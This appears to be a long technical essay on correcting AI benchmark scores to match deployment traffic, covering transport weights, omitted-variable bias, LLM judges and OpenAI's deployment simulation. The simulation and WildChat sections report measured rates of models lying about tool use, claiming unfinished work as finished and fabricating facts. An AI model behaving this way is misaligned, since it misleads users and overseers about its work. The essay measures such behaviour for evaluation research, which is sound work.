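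Some of the gap between 0.028 and 0.25 may arise because the real users had talked to ChatGPT or GPT-4 while the simulators talked to a Qwen model, and people adapt to the assistant they are using. The difference in assistants can't explain why the two representations rank the simulators differently, since all the simulators talked to the same one. The choice of embedding model mattered less. When Mehri and colleagues embedded the behavioural descriptions with other models, the rankings stayed similar, with correlations of 0.87 to 0.97.

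They did not measure whether the behavioural gap changes the tested assistants' scores. For a test of programming knowledge, matching the subject could matter more than matching the behaviour.

### Omitted variables

Suppose two customers of the broadband company send the same message, "Why is my bill higher this month?" The assistant also receives each customer's account record. One customer's discount has ended, which the help pages explain clearly. The other changed plans mid-month, so the assistant has to work out two partial charges. If the evaluator computes embeddings from the messages alone, the two inputs get identical embeddings, even though the assistant is much less likely to answer the second correctly.

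The table divides the billing questions by this unrecorded feature. The assistant still gets 60% of billing questions in the evaluation set right overall.

| Kind of question | Share of evaluation set | Share of traffic | Answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set-up | 80% | 30% | 90% |
| Billing, no change of plan | 15% | 35% | 70% |
| Billing, plan changed mid-month | 5% | 35% | 30% |

Weighting by category again gives 69%. But half of the billing questions in traffic come from customers who changed plans, compared with a quarter in the evaluation set. The true average is 0.3 × 90% + 0.35 × 70% + 0.35 × 30% = 62%. Transport weights based on the messages would have the same problem, because the messages don't show which customers changed plans.

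Statisticians call this omitted-variable bias. *Omitted Variable Bias in Language Models Under Distribution Shift* (Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael, 2026) distinguishes two sources of it: information that is in the text but missing from its representation, and information that was never in the text, such as who wrote or labelled it.

To see when the bias arises, let *w*(*x*) and *s*(*x*) be the weight and expected score when the evaluator knows everything relevant about an input. Let *w*ₕ(*x*) and *s*ₕ(*x*) be their averages over all test items with the same representation. The true score minus the corrected score is then

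Σ *P*(*x*) [*w*(*x*) − *w*ₕ(*x*)] [*s*(*x*) − *s*ₕ(*x*)].

The omitted feature has to affect both brackets to cause an error. If plan changes were equally common among billing questions in testing and in traffic, the first bracket would be zero. If they did not make questions harder, the second would be. In the example, the full weights are 2.33 for ordinary billing questions and 7 for those after a plan change, while both get 3.5 without the account record. The sum is

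0.15 × (2.33 − 3.5) × (0.7 − 0.6) + 0.05 × (7 − 3.5) × (0.3 − 0.6) = −0.07,

which is the gap of 7 percentage points.

Lin and colleagues bound this error using a result from causal inference. In terms of scores, the bound is

size of the error ≤ *r* × *C*_Y × *C*_D × σ × ν.

- σ² is the average squared error when the evaluator predicts individual results from the representation.
- ν² is the average squared weight, which is the dilution factor from reweighting.
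- *C*_Y² is the share of σ² that the omitted features would explain.
- *C*_D² is the proportion by which including those features would increase ν².
- *r* is the size of the correlation between the two brackets, and is at most 1.

For the broadband company, σ² is 0.12, ν² is 2.56, *C*_Y² is 0.05, *C*_D² is 0.32 and *r* is 1. These values give a bound of 0.07, which equals the actual error. Ignoring plan changes makes the corrected score 7 points too high, even though they explain only 5% of the remaining variation in results.

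The evaluator can estimate σ and ν from the data, but the other three terms depend on features that nobody recorded. Lin and colleagues suggest estimating plausible values for these terms by hiding some recorded features and measuring how much they would have contributed. If this gave the values above, the company would report a range of 62% to 76% instead of a single score of 69%. The range is reliable only if the unrecorded features are no stronger than the hidden ones.

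The researchers tested the approach with GPT-4.1. The evaluation set was MATH, a set of competition problems, and the target was MATH-Perturb, which contains altered versions of those problems. Some alterations change surface details such as the numbers, and others change the reasoning needed. A standard correction, which combined density-ratio weights with predicted results, overestimated GPT-4.1's performance on both kinds of altered problem, and by more when the reasoning had changed.

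GPT-4.1 had probably seen the MATH problems during training, but not the altered ones. Earlier exposure to a question can affect a model's score, but the question's text doesn't show whether the model has seen it, so exposure may be an omitted variable for many public benchmarks.

The inferred strength of the omitted variables was also larger when the reasoning had changed, and smallest when GPT-4.1 itself supplied the representation. Several weaker representations gave a ν² close to 1, the value for identical distributions, even though the problems required different reasoning. A poor representation can miss such a difference and make the evaluation set look like an excellent match, so a low dilution factor is reassuring only if the representation captures what makes an item hard.

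Lin and colleagues could work out how strong the omitted variables had to be because they had the correct answers to the altered problems. An evaluator without scored traffic can't do this. Xiang and colleagues avoid the problem by assuming that the errors they correct depend only on the embedding. Their method usually outperformed its rivals, even with embeddings based on word counts, but the assumption would fail for the broadband company, whose two customers sent the same words. Recording whether the customer had recently changed plans would remove the error, but the evaluator would first have to suspect that this mattered.

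## What has been tested on language models

Even when nobody can grade real traffic by hand, an evaluator can often run the model on the reference sample and have another language model judge the answers. The resulting proxy scores are cheap and sometimes wrong, but they are based on real inputs, so they can reflect difficulty that the embedding missed. The experiments closest to a transport-corrected benchmark combine proxy scores on one set of answers with trusted grades on another.

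### Correcting a judge with graded test items

Prediction-powered inference is a common way to combine the two. The judge scores both the reference sample and the evaluation set, where the true grades show how far off it is. The evaluator then adds the judge's average error on the evaluation set to its average score on the reference sample. If test items can have different weights, the estimate is

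(1/*m*) Σⱼ *g*(*yⱼ*) + Σᵢ *wᵢ* [*s*(*xᵢ*) − *g*(*xᵢ*)],

where *g* is the judge's score, *s* the true grade, *yⱼ* one of the *m* reference inputs and *xᵢ* a test item. The weights *wᵢ* add up to 1.

Basic prediction-powered inference gives every test item the same weight, which works if the judge's average error is the same on the test set and on deployment traffic. A doubly robust estimator instead weights the judge's errors by the density ratio. With enough data, it gives the right answer if either the weights or the judge's scores are right.

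Suppose the broadband company's judge accepts 90% of correct answers and 40% of wrong ones. It accepts 85% of set-up answers, of which 90% are correct, and 70% of billing answers, of which 60% are correct. On traffic it accepts 74.5% of answers, although only 69% are correct. On the evaluation set it accepts 82%, although 84% are correct, so the unweighted correction adds 2 points to the traffic estimate and makes it worse. Weighting the errors by the traffic mix of 30% set-up and 70% billing questions gives a correction of 0.3 × 5 − 0.7 × 10 = −5.5 points, which brings the estimate to exactly 69%.

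The last column of the table adds the plan changes that the company didn't record, which lower the true average to 62%.

| Method | Plan changes equally common among billing questions in both sets | Plan changes more common in traffic |
|---|---|---|
| True average | 69% | 62% |
| Test grades, weighted by category | 69% | 69% |
| Judge alone | 74.5% | 71% |
| Judge, unweighted correction | 76.5% | 73% |
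| Judge, weighted correction | 69% | 65.5% |
| Judge, adjusted for its error rates | 69% | 62% |

Weighting the test grades does not capture the plan changes at all. The judge scores the assistant's actual answers and rejects more of them, so combining its scores with weighted errors reduces the estimation error from 7 points to 3.5.

The method in the last row comes from Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*. It uses graded examples to estimate how often the judge accepts correct and wrong answers, then works backwards from the share it accepts in traffic:

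(0.71 − 0.4) / (0.9 − 0.4) = 62%.

Lee and colleagues show that this estimate remains unbiased under shifts that bias prediction-powered inference. It needs no weights, but the judge's two error rates have to be the same in testing and in traffic. The example assumes they are, but they would differ if the judge accepted wrong billing answers more often than wrong set-up answers.

Zhang and colleagues instead use proxy scores to reduce human grading in their estimator for deployment-weighted scores. The judge scores every benchmark item, people grade only some, and density-ratio weights based on each item's profile shift the average towards traffic. The proxy scores provide no information about real inputs, so this method would give 69% in both columns.

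If people grade a share π of the items, and the proxy scores explain a share *R*² of the variation in the weighted grades, using the proxy scores multiplies the variance of the estimate by 1 − (1 − π)*R*². With 100 of 1,000 items graded and an *R*² of 0.8, this factor is 0.28, so 100 grades with proxy scores give the same variance as about 357 grades alone. The result assumes covariate shift and a density ratio that is bounded and known exactly. Zhang and colleagues tested their main method, which estimates accuracy separately for different kinds of item, on eight benchmarks. They derived the deployment-weighted version but ran no experiments on it.

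### When the model changes

OTROPE, the method of Xiang and colleagues, uses transport weights in the formula above. It addresses a change of model, not a change of prompts. People have graded answers from an older model, and the evaluator wants to know how a newer model would score on prompts from the same distribution. The evaluator:

1. Computes an embedding for each prompt and answer. When the grades are human choices between two answers, the embedding covers both answers. The experiments reduced its 2,048 numbers to 128.
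2. Chooses weights for the graded answers that bring them as close as possible to the new model's answers in Wasserstein distance. This is the nearest-neighbour problem with some entropic smoothing.
3. Has one or more judges score the new model's answers, and averages the scores.
4. Adds the weighted average of the judges' errors on the graded answers.

The theory assumes that there are graded answers near every kind of answer the new model gives, and that the judge's error varies smoothly with the embedding. The second assumption is easier to meet than it would be if the scores themselves had to vary smoothly. For example, two questions about a cancellation fee that differ only in saying "before" or "after" can have opposite scores, but the judge's error is zero on both if it marks both correctly.

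Under these assumptions, OTROPE approaches the true score as the data grow, even with a bad judge. If the judge becomes accurate on every input, OTROPE approaches the true score with any weights that add up to 1. Xiang and colleagues call this a form of double robustness. The guarantee for a bad judge is weak in practice, because part of the error bound shrinks only as fast as the matching distance. At the 24 dimensions Xiang and colleagues estimated for Chatbot Arena, doubling the number of graded answers reduces that part by about 3%.

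The Chatbot Arena experiments aimed to estimate how often GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 Turbo would beat four early models. The graded data were 1,600 human choices between an answer from one of those four models and an answer from Koala-13B, an early open model. Five small language models served as judges, and a trained network combined their verdicts. A second set of experiments used RewardBench 2, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the new model, alone or pooled with human answers.

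| New model | Unweighted correction | Density-ratio correction | OTROPE | Grades of the new model that would do as well as OTROPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 8.6 | 8.8 | 4.9 | about 50 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 7.5 | 6.5 | 1.0 | about 1,500 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet and humans | 10.5 | 12.9 | 7.1 | about 14 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 13.9 | 12.5 | 10.3 | about 8 |

*Average error in the estimated win rate, in percentage points.*

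OTROPE had the smallest error in every row. It also did better than DeepSeek-V3.1, a much larger model, which was off by 15 to 23 points when used as the only judge. The density-ratio figures may understate what that method can do. Xiang and colleagues divide its correction by the number of graded answers instead of the total weight, so the correction almost disappears when most of the weights are close to zero.

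The last column is a rough calculation of how many randomly chosen answers from the new model people would have to grade to get an equally accurate estimate. For a true win rate *p* and *k* grades, the average error is about 0.8 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*k*). In three of the four cases, an estimate from 50 or fewer new grades would have been as accurate as OTROPE's estimate from at least 1,400 old ones.

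In the pooled RewardBench 2 case, most of OTROPE's improvement came from measuring the judges' errors. The judges' uncorrected scores were off by 25 to 30 points, and applying transport weights directly to the human grades left errors of 24 to 27 points. With the largest sample, correcting the judges' scores without transport weights reduced the error to about 10 points. Adding the weights, as OTROPE does, reduced it by about 3 more, to about 7. This was a hard case for transport because the graded answers covered the new ones poorly. Xiang and colleagues report no such breakdown for Chatbot Arena, where coverage was better.

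The results also depend on choices that an evaluator could not check without grades for the new model. When the researchers kept 64 dimensions of the embedding instead of 128, the error for GPT-3.5 Turbo rose from 1.0 to 7.6 points, close to the unweighted correction's 8.0, while the error for GPT-4 stayed at 4.9. On RewardBench 2, each repetition for Claude 3.5 Sonnet drew 1,400 of 1,408 graded comparisons, so the data hardly changed, yet the error had a standard deviation of 7.7 points. A few heavily weighted comparisons may have largely determined the estimate.

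In the simulations, Xiang and colleagues gave OTROPE an embedding that contained exactly the features that determined the score. When the average answer shifted, OTROPE beat the alternatives, though its error grew with the size of the shift. When only the spread of the answers changed, the unweighted correction did slightly better than OTROPE.

The formula does not require the prompts to stay the same, so an evaluator could use a graded evaluation set in place of the old model's answers, and answers to real traffic in place of the new model's. But Xiang and colleagues justify their overlap assumption partly on the grounds that both models answer prompts from the same distribution, an argument that does not apply when the prompt distribution changes.

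Weights were less useful in a second study of changing models. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (Landesberg and Narayan, 2025) compared five configurations of a language model on 4,961 prompts from Chatbot Arena, with GPT-5's grades treated as the true ones. The researchers first tried to evaluate each configuration by reweighting logged answers from one of them. Each answer's weight was the probability that the configuration being evaluated would produce it, divided by the probability that the logged configuration would. Smoothing these weights raised the effective sample size from under 1% of the data to over 80%, but the method still ranked pairs of configurations correctly only 47% of the time, slightly worse than guessing. Smoothing made the weights more even, but the logs still contained few answers of the kinds that the other configurations usually gave.

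Generating new answers from each configuration and scoring them with a calibrated judge ranked 94% of pairs correctly. Adding a weighted correction did not improve on this, which suggests that a well-calibrated judge can leave little error for any weights to correct. The result doesn't rule out transport weights, because the weights tested came from probabilities of whole answers, which are far more erratic than distances between embeddings.

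That calibration can fail. In the same study, the judge badly overrated a configuration designed to be unhelpful. Landesberg and Narayan detected this by grading a small sample of that configuration's answers, and they recommend this check for every new model or group of users.

### When the prompts change

Shi, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Importance Sampling is All You Need*, kept the model fixed and changed the prompts, which is closer to an evaluator's problem. Their method, BIS, predicts a model's score on one programming benchmark from its results on another. They used BigCodeBench, with 1,140 tasks, and a combination of HumanEval and its variants, with 992. They computed an embedding of each prompt, trained one neural network per benchmark to estimate how probable an embedding was, and used the ratio of the two probabilities as a weight. They then capped the weights at the 90th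 percentile.

The predicted CodeBLEU scores for four CodeLlama models were off by an average of 1.1 percentage points. CodeBLEU measures how closely a program resembles a reference solution, not whether the program works. For one model, Shi and colleagues also measured the share of programs that passed tests, and the prediction errors were −2.2 and +2.1 points.

These errors look small, but the two benchmarks may have had similar average scores to begin with. Shi and colleagues do not report how well the plain average on the first benchmark would have predicted the second. If a model scores 3 points lower on one benchmark than on the other, predicting each average from the other gives errors of −3 and +3. Two of the comparison methods, linear and ridge regression, have equal and opposite errors like these for all four models, so they probably predicted little more than the plain average.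 Their mean error was about 1.7 points, and the plain average would probably have had a similar error.

On that reading, BIS improved on the plain average by about 0.6 points at its best settings. Shi and colleagues also tried five other values for the number of samples their networks used and four other cut-offs for the weights. Seven of these nine alternatives had a larger mean error than the apparent plain average, one matched it, and one did about as well as BIS. The errors for passing tests, −2.2 and +2.1, are also nearly equal in size and opposite in sign, so the weights may have had little effect there. An evaluator without scores on the second benchmark could not identify the settings that worked.

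Sample size also affected the errors. With only 100 prompts from each benchmark, they ranged from 6 to 17 points. This is a practical concern because evaluators' graded sets are often no larger.

In an earlier project, *MixEval*, Ni, Xue and colleagues (2024) compared their results with real users' preferences. They trained a language model to find questions in Common Crawl, a large public archive of web pages, and collected about two million. For each question in a sample, they used embeddings to pick the most similar item from a pool of existing benchmarks, with a limit on the item's length. Apart from the length limit, the average score is the nearest-neighbour transport estimate if an item counts each time it is chosen.

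The resulting benchmark, MixEval, had 4,000 items, and its ranking of models had a correlation of 0.93 with the Chatbot Arena leaderboard of May 2024. The often-quoted correlation of 0.96 is for MixEval-Hard, a subset of 1,000 items that Ni and colleagues selected mainly for difficulty, so similarity to web questions cannot fully explain it.

Matching individual items seemed to help. Ni and colleagues built another mixture with the same share of questions from each benchmark as MixEval, but chose the questions at random. This mixture's scores correlated much less with the leaderboard. MixEval's scores were also stable across five versions built from different samples of web questions. A model's score had an average standard deviation of 0.36 points, even though most of the benchmark items differed between versions.

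Topic similarity alone did not ensure a high correlation with Chatbot Arena. BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions taken from Google searches, was among the benchmarks closest to the web questions, but its correlation was only 0.37. GSM8K, which contains only school mathematics problems, had a correlation of 0.78. Ni and colleagues suggest that difficulty is one of the other factors.

MixEval offers limited evidence about corrected scores. Its reference sample came from web pages, not from messages to an AI model. A correlation between rankings also does not show whether any one score is accurate. If every model did 20 points worse on real questions than on their nearest benchmark items, the ranking would stay the same but every score would be 20 points too high.

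### When the judge meets an unfamiliar task

A correction that relies on a judge must also account for changes in the judge's accuracy. In *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, Afrin and Shihab (2026) gave thirteen language models answers from eight tasks, including arithmetic, programming and summarising, and asked them to state the probability that each answer was correct. Such probabilities are often overconfident, but a simple formula fitted to graded answers can correct them. The researchers fitted the formula on one task and applied it to another, for 1,176 combinations of judge, tasks and answering model.

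In the main set of 448 combinations, a two-parameter formula fitted on the first task made the judge's probabilities less accurate on the second in 34% of cases. The mean squared error between the stated probability and the outcome was 0.362 with or without density-ratio weights. A classifier could usually tell the two tasks apart perfectly from the text of the questions, so there was no overlap for the weights to use. After the researchers capped the largest weights, nearly all were equal, and the effective sample size was 23.9 out of 24. An evaluator who looked only at that number would have concluded that the two tasks matched almost perfectly.

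The weighting code itself worked on artificial data with enough overlap, reducing the error from 0.324 to 0.256, about as much as the true weights did.

Sixteen graded answers from the new task were much more useful. A one-parameter formula fitted to them reduced the average error by 0.171, compared with 0.052 for the formula from the other task, and made the probabilities worse in only 9% of cases. Fitting the one-parameter formula to all seven other tasks together reduced the average error by nearly as much, 0.163, without any grades from the new task, but made the probabilities worse in 17% of cases.

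The tasks in this study differ from each other more than an evaluation set usually differs from its traffic, and each had only 40 questions. More generally, Afrin and Shihab prove that without grades from traffic, no method can guarantee an accurate estimate unless it makes an assumption that connects traffic to the graded data, such as covariate shift. Suppose all traffic consists of one input, which the model answers correctly 25% of the time in one scenario and 75% in another. The evaluator has the same data in both scenarios, so any method must give the same estimate in both, and that estimate is wrong by at least 25 points in at least one of them.

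### The missing experiment

None of these studies fits transport weights between an evaluation set and deployment traffic and then compares the corrected score with people's grades of that traffic, and apparently no other published study does either. OTROPE comes closest in method, but its prompts come from one distribution. BIS changes the prompts, but only from one benchmark to another. OpenAI's deployment simulation compared forecasts with later traffic, but it replayed real conversations and had no benchmark to correct.

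The experiment would need an assistant with logged conversations and an evaluation set that people have already graded. Researchers would draw two random samples of conversations from the same month, so that changes in traffic over time could not affect the result. The first, left ungraded, would be the reference sample. People would grade the assistant's answers in the second, using the same instructions as for the evaluation set, and the researchers would keep those grades sealed.

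They would then predict the average grade in the sealed sample in several ways:

- the plain average on the evaluation set;
- the same grades weighted by topic, by density ratio and by transport;
- a judge's scores on the reference sample, uncorrected;
- the judge's scores with an unweighted and with a transport-weighted correction.

The researchers would have to fix the embedding, the number of dimensions and the amount of smoothing before opening the sealed grades, because the results of OTROPE and BIS depended heavily on such settings. They would also need to repeat the test with several assistants and evaluation sets, since any method can come close once by luck.

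With 2,000 sealed grades and a true average near 69%, the margin of error would be about 2 percentage points, small enough to distinguish an uncorrected score of 84% from a good correction. The fairest comparison is with a small random sample of graded traffic. For a true average of 69%, 100 grades give a standard error of 4.6 points. A correction that is typically off by 3.5 points would therefore be about as accurate as 175 grades, and one that is off by 10 points would be about as accurate as 20. People who can grade more conversations than the equivalent number don't need the correction.

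A small version may be possible with existing data, because the Warsaw researchers know which page answers each generated question and about half of the students' questions. Someone could match each of those student questions to its nearest generated question and compare the predicted success rate with the actual one. The students' questions were harder within most topics, so a match that mainly captures topic would probably close only part of the gap.

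## What the reference sample must be

Condition 3 requires the reference sample to represent the traffic that the model will receive after release, because a correction can match an evaluation set perfectly to last month's logs and still forecast next month badly. The sample should be a recent random draw from the traffic of interest, and large enough to include rare inputs. Its inputs should be counted in the same unit as the score being forecast, and privacy filters should not have removed anything important from it.

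### Drawing the sample

Logs usually leave some users out. Suppose the broadband company can't use questions from business customers, who send 20% of all questions. If the assistant answers 69% of home customers' questions correctly and 50% of business customers', its true average is 0.8 × 69% + 0.2 × 50% ≈ 65%. An evaluation set that matched the logs perfectly would give 69%. The error is the excluded share multiplied by the difference between the two groups' scores.

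A random sample of messages also differs from a random sample of conversations. Suppose 90 of every 100 conversations contain one question and the other 10 contain ten questions each. The long conversations then contain 53% of all questions. If the assistant gets 5% of questions wrong in short conversations and 10% in long ones, it gets 7.6% of all questions wrong. If its mistakes are independent, 11% of conversations contain at least one. Either figure could be the right one to forecast, but the evaluator has to sample questions for the first and conversations for the second. For an agent, the unit is usually a whole task, because the benchmark scores the finished work and not each message.

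Sample size matters more for rare inputs than for the average score. A kind of request that makes up 0.1% of traffic is missing from 37% of random samples of 1,000 inputs, and no weighting scheme can then account for it. The evaluator needs about 3,000 inputs for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, and about 100,000 to estimate its share to within about 10% of its true value.

Privacy filters can change inputs or remove them. If a customer asks why a bill rose from £30 to £42 on 3 March, a filter that deletes amounts and dates leaves a question nobody can answer. Other filters remove unusual inputs. *Clio* (2024) describes Anthropic's tool for summarising how people use its Claude models. The tool groups conversations into clusters and discards clusters with too few conversations or accounts. *CLIOPATRA* (2026), a study of how private information can leak from such summaries, gives 50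 conversations as an example of the cut-off. That cut-off would remove 1,000 topics with 20 conversations each, a total of 20,000 conversations.

### OpenAI's deployment simulation

OpenAI's deployment simulation uses real traffic to forecast how often a new model will misbehave. Williams and colleagues proceed as follows:

1. They draw user messages at random from the recent traffic of the model in use, and keep the conversation that led up to each one.
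2. They delete the old model's reply and everything after it, and have the new model write a reply instead.
3. Automated graders based on GPT-5 Thinking check each new reply for particular kinds of misbehaviour. The share of replies with each kind is the forecast.
4. After the release, they run the same graders on the new model's real replies and compare the results.

The method uses the reference sample as the test, so it involves no separate evaluation set and no weights. It replays only one reply per conversation. The earlier replies still come from the old model, so the sample includes follow-up questions that users might not have needed to ask the new model.

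Williams and colleagues used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, covering the reasoning versions of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. They included only users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. They left out temporary chats, conversations with attached files, and traffic from employees, Enterprise customers, the API and the coding agent Codex. They say their results best represent the remaining traffic. They also measured the real rates on this same traffic, so a good forecast is not evidence about the excluded traffic.

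They compared the simulation with OpenAI's Challenging Prompts, a set of real prompts that had provoked misbehaviour. The comparison covers nine categories of disallowed content, such as harassment, at each of three releases. For each case, they checked whether the method correctly predicted a rise or a fall.

| Actual change in the rate | Cases | Simulation correct | Challenging Prompts correct |
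|---|---|---|---|
| At least 1.5-fold | 13 | 12 | 7 |
| Less than 1.5-fold | 14 | 8 | 9 |

For small changes, neither method did much better than guessing. Three of the six large changes that Challenging Prompts missed were in extremist content. None of the models gave an unsafe answer to those prompts, so the results couldn't indicate a direction.

Predicting the rate itself is harder. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of 1.5-fold, so for a true rate of 10 per 100,000, the forecast would typically be about 15 or 7. For GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues registered forecasts for 20 kinds of misbehaviour before the release and revised them afterwards, but before looking at the outcomes.

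On average, these forecasts were no more accurate than assuming that GPT-5.4 would misbehave as often as GPT-5.2 (p = 0.66), though they were more accurate in 11 of the 20 categories. The simulation was close on lying about tools, forecasting a rise from 65 to 198 cases per 100,000 replies when the actual rate was 207. But it forecast that fabricated facts would fall from 268 to 127, and they rose to 322.

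The simulation was closer than the old rates in 8 of the 11 categories that changed at least 1.5-fold, and in 3 of the other 9, but an evaluator can't know before the release which categories will change. The forecast differed from GPT-5.2's measured rate by at least 1.5-fold in 8 categories, and the rate moved in the predicted direction in 5 of them. Directions were more reliable in the table above because Williams and colleagues derived them by comparing simulations of both models, which cancels any error the two share.

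### How much traffic changes

Williams and colleagues replayed GPT-5.4 on conversations from its own deployment (12 to 26 March) and from GPT-5.2's (11 December to 31 January) to separate the effect of changing traffic from errors caused by the test environment. With the model and test environment held constant, the choice of conversations changed the estimated rates by at most about 2.5-fold. Some of that difference must be chance, because a behaviour that occurs once in 100,000 replies would appear only about twice in 200,000.

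Misbehaviour rates also varied while the same model stayed in use. In the typical category, this variation was larger than the change from one model to the next. The change between models was larger only in the categories that changed most. Some of the variation came from OpenAI's updates to the models' standing instructions rather than from users.

Williams and colleagues had drawn on a long period to get broad coverage, and concluded that the most recent traffic would probably have been a better choice. A very short period has its own cost, which is a small sample. Suppose the broadband company can grade 500 logged questions from each week, and the assistant's score falls by half a point a week as customers' questions get harder. The typical error in estimating the current score, combining sampling error and outdated questions, is then:

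| Period covered | Sampling error | Error from older questions | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 week | 2.1 points | 0.3 points | 2.1 points |
| 3 weeks | 1.2 points | 0.8 points | 1.4 points |
| 8 weeks | 0.7 points | 2.0 points | 2.1 points |

A company with 50,000 usable questions a week would do best with the latest week or less.

Traffic can change even if individual users' habits don't. Hicke and Tomlinson (2026), in *Adopt ≠ Adapt*, studied Microsoft's Bing Copilot from April to September 2024. Simple factual lookups fell from 62% to 49% of tasks, while requests to write text rose from 6% to 12%. They also followed about 12,000 individual users, whose habits barely changed. The shift came mainly from new users, who behaved differently from earlier ones. An evaluator who built a reference sample from a fixed panel of long-standing users would have missed most of the shift.

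Seegmiller and Preum found a similar pattern in WildChat, where prompts differed more the further apart they were in time. The models they trained on older prompts also fell further behind as the gap grew.

### An older public sample

Researchers outside AI companies usually have to rely on public logs such as WildChat, whose users agreed to share their conversations in exchange for free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 of these conversations with each of three newer models and compared the results with real misbehaviour rates.

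Estimates from WildChat were off by 2.44-fold on average, compared with 1.75-fold for estimates from recent ChatGPT traffic. If the true rate is 20 per 100,000, a 2.44-fold error gives an estimate of 49 or 8, and a 1.75-fold error gives 35 or 11. In 64% of comparisons between two models, the WildChat estimates also correctly predicted which would misbehave more, while guessing would be right 50% of the time. This is a good result for a sample that was two to three years old.

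WildChat was much less accurate for the kinds of misbehaviour most connected with agents. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) reports errors about 37 times as large in six such categories, including lying about tools and claiming to have finished unfinished work. A few very large errors probably account for most of that figure. By another measure in the same study, the average error was only 3.6-fold across eight categories, including these six.

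The likely cause is that WildChat contains few tasks that are long or need tools. About two thirds of the conversations that Sheahan and Carroll used had at most two user messages, and 3% consisted of a single greeting.

WildChat's users are unusual too. Hicke and Tomlinson examined a larger version of the dataset and found that its mix of tasks most resembled Copilot's heaviest users'. At the end of the period they studied, 55% of WildChat's tasks were requests to write text, compared with 12% of Copilot's. The later months also contain many prompts built from identical templates, which suggests that people were using the free service to run automated jobs.

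Weighting could correct some of this. OpenAI could test it with data it already has, by weighting the replayed WildChat conversations to match recent ChatGPT traffic and checking whether the average error falls from 2.44-fold towards 1.75-fold. Even perfect weights would probably not reduce the error much below 1.75-fold, because that is the error when OpenAI replays the recent traffic itself. Weighting would also make rare behaviours harder to measure. A behaviour with a rate of 10 per 100,000 appears about ten times in the WildChat sample, but if weighting reduced the effective sample size to 20,000, the estimate would be about as precise as one based on two cases.

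Ranking models may not require a representative sample. Sheahan and Carroll had GPT-5.4 judge how often models from four companies misbehaved on WildChat prompts. For 11 of the models, they compared the ranking with one from Petri, an Anthropic tool that generates conversations to provoke serious misbehaviour. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.97, even though the inputs were different. Sheahan and Carroll suggest that both rankings may reflect a general difference in quality between the models. As with MixEval, though, a correct ranking does not mean that the rates are accurate.

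### Why not score the traffic itself?

An evaluator needs a reference sample to fit transport weights, but anyone who has one can run the model on it and score the replies directly, as OpenAI does. Weighting a benchmark uses the same sample less effectively, because it takes into account what users ask but not how the model answers them. Both scores are subject to sampling and grading errors, but the weighted score also has errors from imperfect matches and from anything the embedding leaves out, so an evaluator needs a specific reason to prefer it.

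One possible reason is that real inputs come without correct answers. This is not a problem for much of OpenAI's forecasting, because a grader can recognise harassment without an answer key. But someone has to check the contract to judge whether the broadband assistant is right about a cancellation fee. If each check takes ten minutes, grading 100 answers takes about 17 hours and gives an estimate as good as many of the corrections tested so far. The case for a correction is stronger if an expert needs four hours to check each answer, since 100 answers would then take ten weeks of full-time work. Even then, the expert could record the correct answers and reuse them to test later models.

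Some questions, including many from the Warsaw students, have no answer that anyone can check. Weighting does not solve this problem, because it gives such a question the score of the nearest test item. That item has a known answer only because its author chose a question that could be answered.

Another reason is that a real task may be impossible to repeat. An agent may have worked on files, databases or websites that have since changed, whereas a benchmark task comes with a working sandbox. For the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI replayed 54,218 coding tasks from its own staff, using only those whose conversation and files it could recover. Another model imitated the tools' responses. GPT-6 Astra's replies received 34 flags for serious misbehaviour, compared with 73 for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI treats this as evidence about risks inside the company, not as a direct measure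 of safety for customers, whose traffic is different.

Tasks with recoverable files are not a random sample even of the staff's own work. The requests usually survive even when the files do not, so an evaluator could weight the recoverable tasks until their requests resembled those of all the staff's tasks. The match should be closer than between a benchmark and traffic, since the same people wrote both sets of requests. The weighting would still fail if the unrecoverable tasks were harder in ways that the requests don't show, for example because they relied more on live systems.

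The best argument for a correction is that many evaluators, including regulators, academics and rival companies, can't read a lab's private traffic logs. They could ask the lab to run their tests on its traffic, which would probably be more accurate than weighting a benchmark. But they would have to trust the lab to run the tests properly, and the lab could not easily send its users' conversations to a competitor's model. If the lab published weights for a public evaluation set, anyone could apply them to any model.

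### What a lab could publish

The simplest option is to publish the share of traffic in each category. These shares reveal little about individual users, but they correct only the mix of categories, so they would miss the effect of plan changes on the broadband company's score. Shares for combinations of features, such as billing questions from customers who recently changed plans, would correct more of the error.

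Embeddings contain more detail but are a poor substitute for anonymous data. Elaasar and Lopes found that software can sometimes reconstruct a short text word for word from its embedding. Written summaries also carry risks. *Clio* notes that formal privacy guarantees are hard to apply to its detailed descriptions, and *CLIOPATRA* is about extracting private information from such summaries.

Nearest-neighbour transport weights need much less information. The lab would only have to publish how many logged inputs were nearest to each item in a public evaluation set, without sharing any prompts or embeddings.

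Exact counts can still reveal information about individual inputs, for instance if only one input matches a very unusual test item. A method for generating artificial data from private records addresses this problem. *Differentially Private Synthetic Data via Foundation Model APIs 1* (2023) uses it for images, and *Differentially Private Synthetic Data via APIs 4* (2026) uses it for tables of data. The method matches each private record to the most similar artificial one, counts the matches for each artificial record, and adds random noise to every count. With enough noise, the counts satisfy differential privacy, a guarantee that adding, removing or changing any one record would barely change the probability of any published result.

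*Understanding Private Evolution as Learning-Augmented Clustering* (2026) gives the standard deviation of the noise as

σ = 2√(*T* ln(1.25/δ)) / ε,

where *T* is the number of times the software counts votes from the same records, and smaller values of ε and δ mean stronger privacy. For one set of counts with ε = 1 and δ = one in a million, σ is about 7.5 votes.

The effect on a benchmark score depends on how many logged inputs the lab uses. If *sᵢ* is the score on item *i*, *s̄* the weighted average and *m* the number of logged inputs, the noise adds an error with a standard deviation of about

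σ √(Σ(*sᵢ* − *s̄*)²) / *m*.

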